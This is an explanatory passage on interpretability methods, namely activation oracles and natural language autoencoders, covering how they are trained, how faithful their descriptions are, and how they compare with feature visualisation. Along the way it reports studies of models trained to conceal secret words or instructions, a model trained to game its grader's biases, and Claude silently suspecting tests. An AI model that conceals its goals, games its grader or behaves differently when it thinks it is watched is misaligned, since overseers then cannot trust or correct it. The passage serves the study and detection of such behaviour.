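The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can also accept a latent's direction or a difference between two activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

When tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, where models followed instructions they were trained to conceal, the figures were 59% and 52%. However, the oracle often guesses because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

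Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on the labels of about 45,000 latents. It became much better at describing single latents, but GPT-5 mini still did at least as well with the ordinary method of labelling them from dataset examples.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. They consist of two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser writes a description z of an activation h, and a reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training has these steps:

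1. Have another language model summarise many snippets of text, and train both copies to translate between the summaries and the matching activations.
2. Collect new activations and have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each.
3. Reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and train the reconstructor to reduce the same error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

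1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first step reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before Claude wrote any, which suggested Claude took the user for a Russian speaker. The team then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle.

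This method takes a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements. Bazzani and Mossing gave one of them an activation from a text about a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards. The description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. A reader can check such details against the text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning in the same way.

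Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that the name stands for the dynasty and recover the activation accurately, even if the text never mentions that king.

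A verbaliser can also score well by copying the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, and it explained 64% of the variance. A full autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions explained about 80%. Copying could therefore account for much of a high score.

More training doesn't solve the problem either. Reconstruction kept improving in their experiments, but after the first 100 rounds the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of an old text or the method behind an answer in mathematics. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vague, while adding this reward only for a final 50 rounds made them more accurate but slightly vaguer. These results support Šekrst and Geld's objection, since they show that reconstruction can improve while the descriptions become less useful.

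The most direct control is to withhold the activations. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for facts such as a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder given activations averaged 64% accuracy across six tasks. The same language model, given only the text, also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. Success on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a method extracts anything beyond the input.

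A verbaliser may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. A faithful verbaliser would have scored zero, but theirs scored 12% to 45% with LatentQA training, depending on the question.

Later tests were more favourable to the verbalisers. Karvonen and colleagues reversed the arrangement, so that only the model under study had access to the invented facts. Their oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for three open models, compared with about 5% for the untrained method, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to models with secret words, without retraining them, and the descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of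 positions. The word never appeared in the text, so the verbaliser could not have copied it, although it might have guessed it from the hints.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, because the concept may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. As a partial remedy, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree closely enough.

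Because one description can mix true and false statements, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each statement separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this by deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to verify any single statement. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. This hardly worsened reconstruction, so the verbaliser's wording probably did not contain a hidden code.

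*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a related method by keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed and swapping the activation. If the ranking stays the same, it can't depend on the activation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct the source text from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about that text. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general content than the best alternative. Errors are easier to trace because the intermediate text is visible, but the method misses anything the activation contains beyond the text.

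Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then converted both versions into vectors. Adding the difference to Claude's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This might only show that the vector promotes the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, which is harder to explain as the vector promoting a word that appears in the description.

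They also checked whether the descriptions changed with Claude's situation. The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, but in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten evaluations, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of suspicion indicated by the descriptions.

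But a description that tracks the model's situation may not help predict what the model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite experiments in which several such methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Units or whole vectors

Like feature visualisation, labelling from dataset examples requires a unit, because the program has to rank passages by a single number. Projection and steering need only a vector, which can be a latent's direction, a whole activation or the difference between two activations. An attribution graph requires decomposing every layer it covers into units, but these don't have to be latents. Arora and colleagues, for example, traced the "Austin" answer through neurons.

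Verbal decoding can take the whole vector, so it doesn't matter whether the concept lies in one neuron, a direction or a more complicated pattern. This helped when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting biases. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions did mention exploiting biases, and auditing agents that used the descriptions could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data.

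However, a description of a whole vector concerns what the model represents at one token of one text. Unlike a label for a unit, it does not show which other texts would activate a given latent.

### Comparison with feature visualisation

The table compares the methods as researchers apply them to language models.

| Method | Cost per unit | Reach beyond the dataset | Causal evidence | Readability |
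|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | 1 to 8 minutes of GPU time for a search, or seconds with a trained generator | Yes, including text nobody would write | Shows what activates the unit, not what the unit does | Often gibberish, sometimes with a clear theme |
| Labelled dataset examples | About 2 to 9 cents | None, unless an agent writes new tests | None without an intervention | A sentence, though it may be vague |
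| Effect on outputs | One matrix multiplication, or a few generated texts | Yes, since projection needs no text and steering works on any prompt | Steering shows what the unit can do | A list of tokens or a sample of text |
| Attribution graph | One graph per prompt, after training the transcoders | Any prompt, one at a time | Estimated effects that need an intervention to confirm | Requires expertise and good labels |
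| Verbal decoding | One answer per activation, after training | Any prompt, one at a time | None, unless researchers edit the description and steer with it | Plain prose, with some false details |

At nine cents per latent, labelling and scoring a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents would cost about $1,500. Running ADAPT on the same dictionary would occupy a GPU for 15 days, and someone would still have to interpret the texts. A trained generator would avoid most of that computation, but its texts lead to worse descriptions than real texts do.

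Feature visualisation has a clearer advantage in the range of inputs it can find. The search doesn't need a feature's label to start from, so it can expose a wrong label, as it did in ContextBench. An agent that writes its own test prompts could find the same mistake, but only if it wrote a prompt that exposed it.
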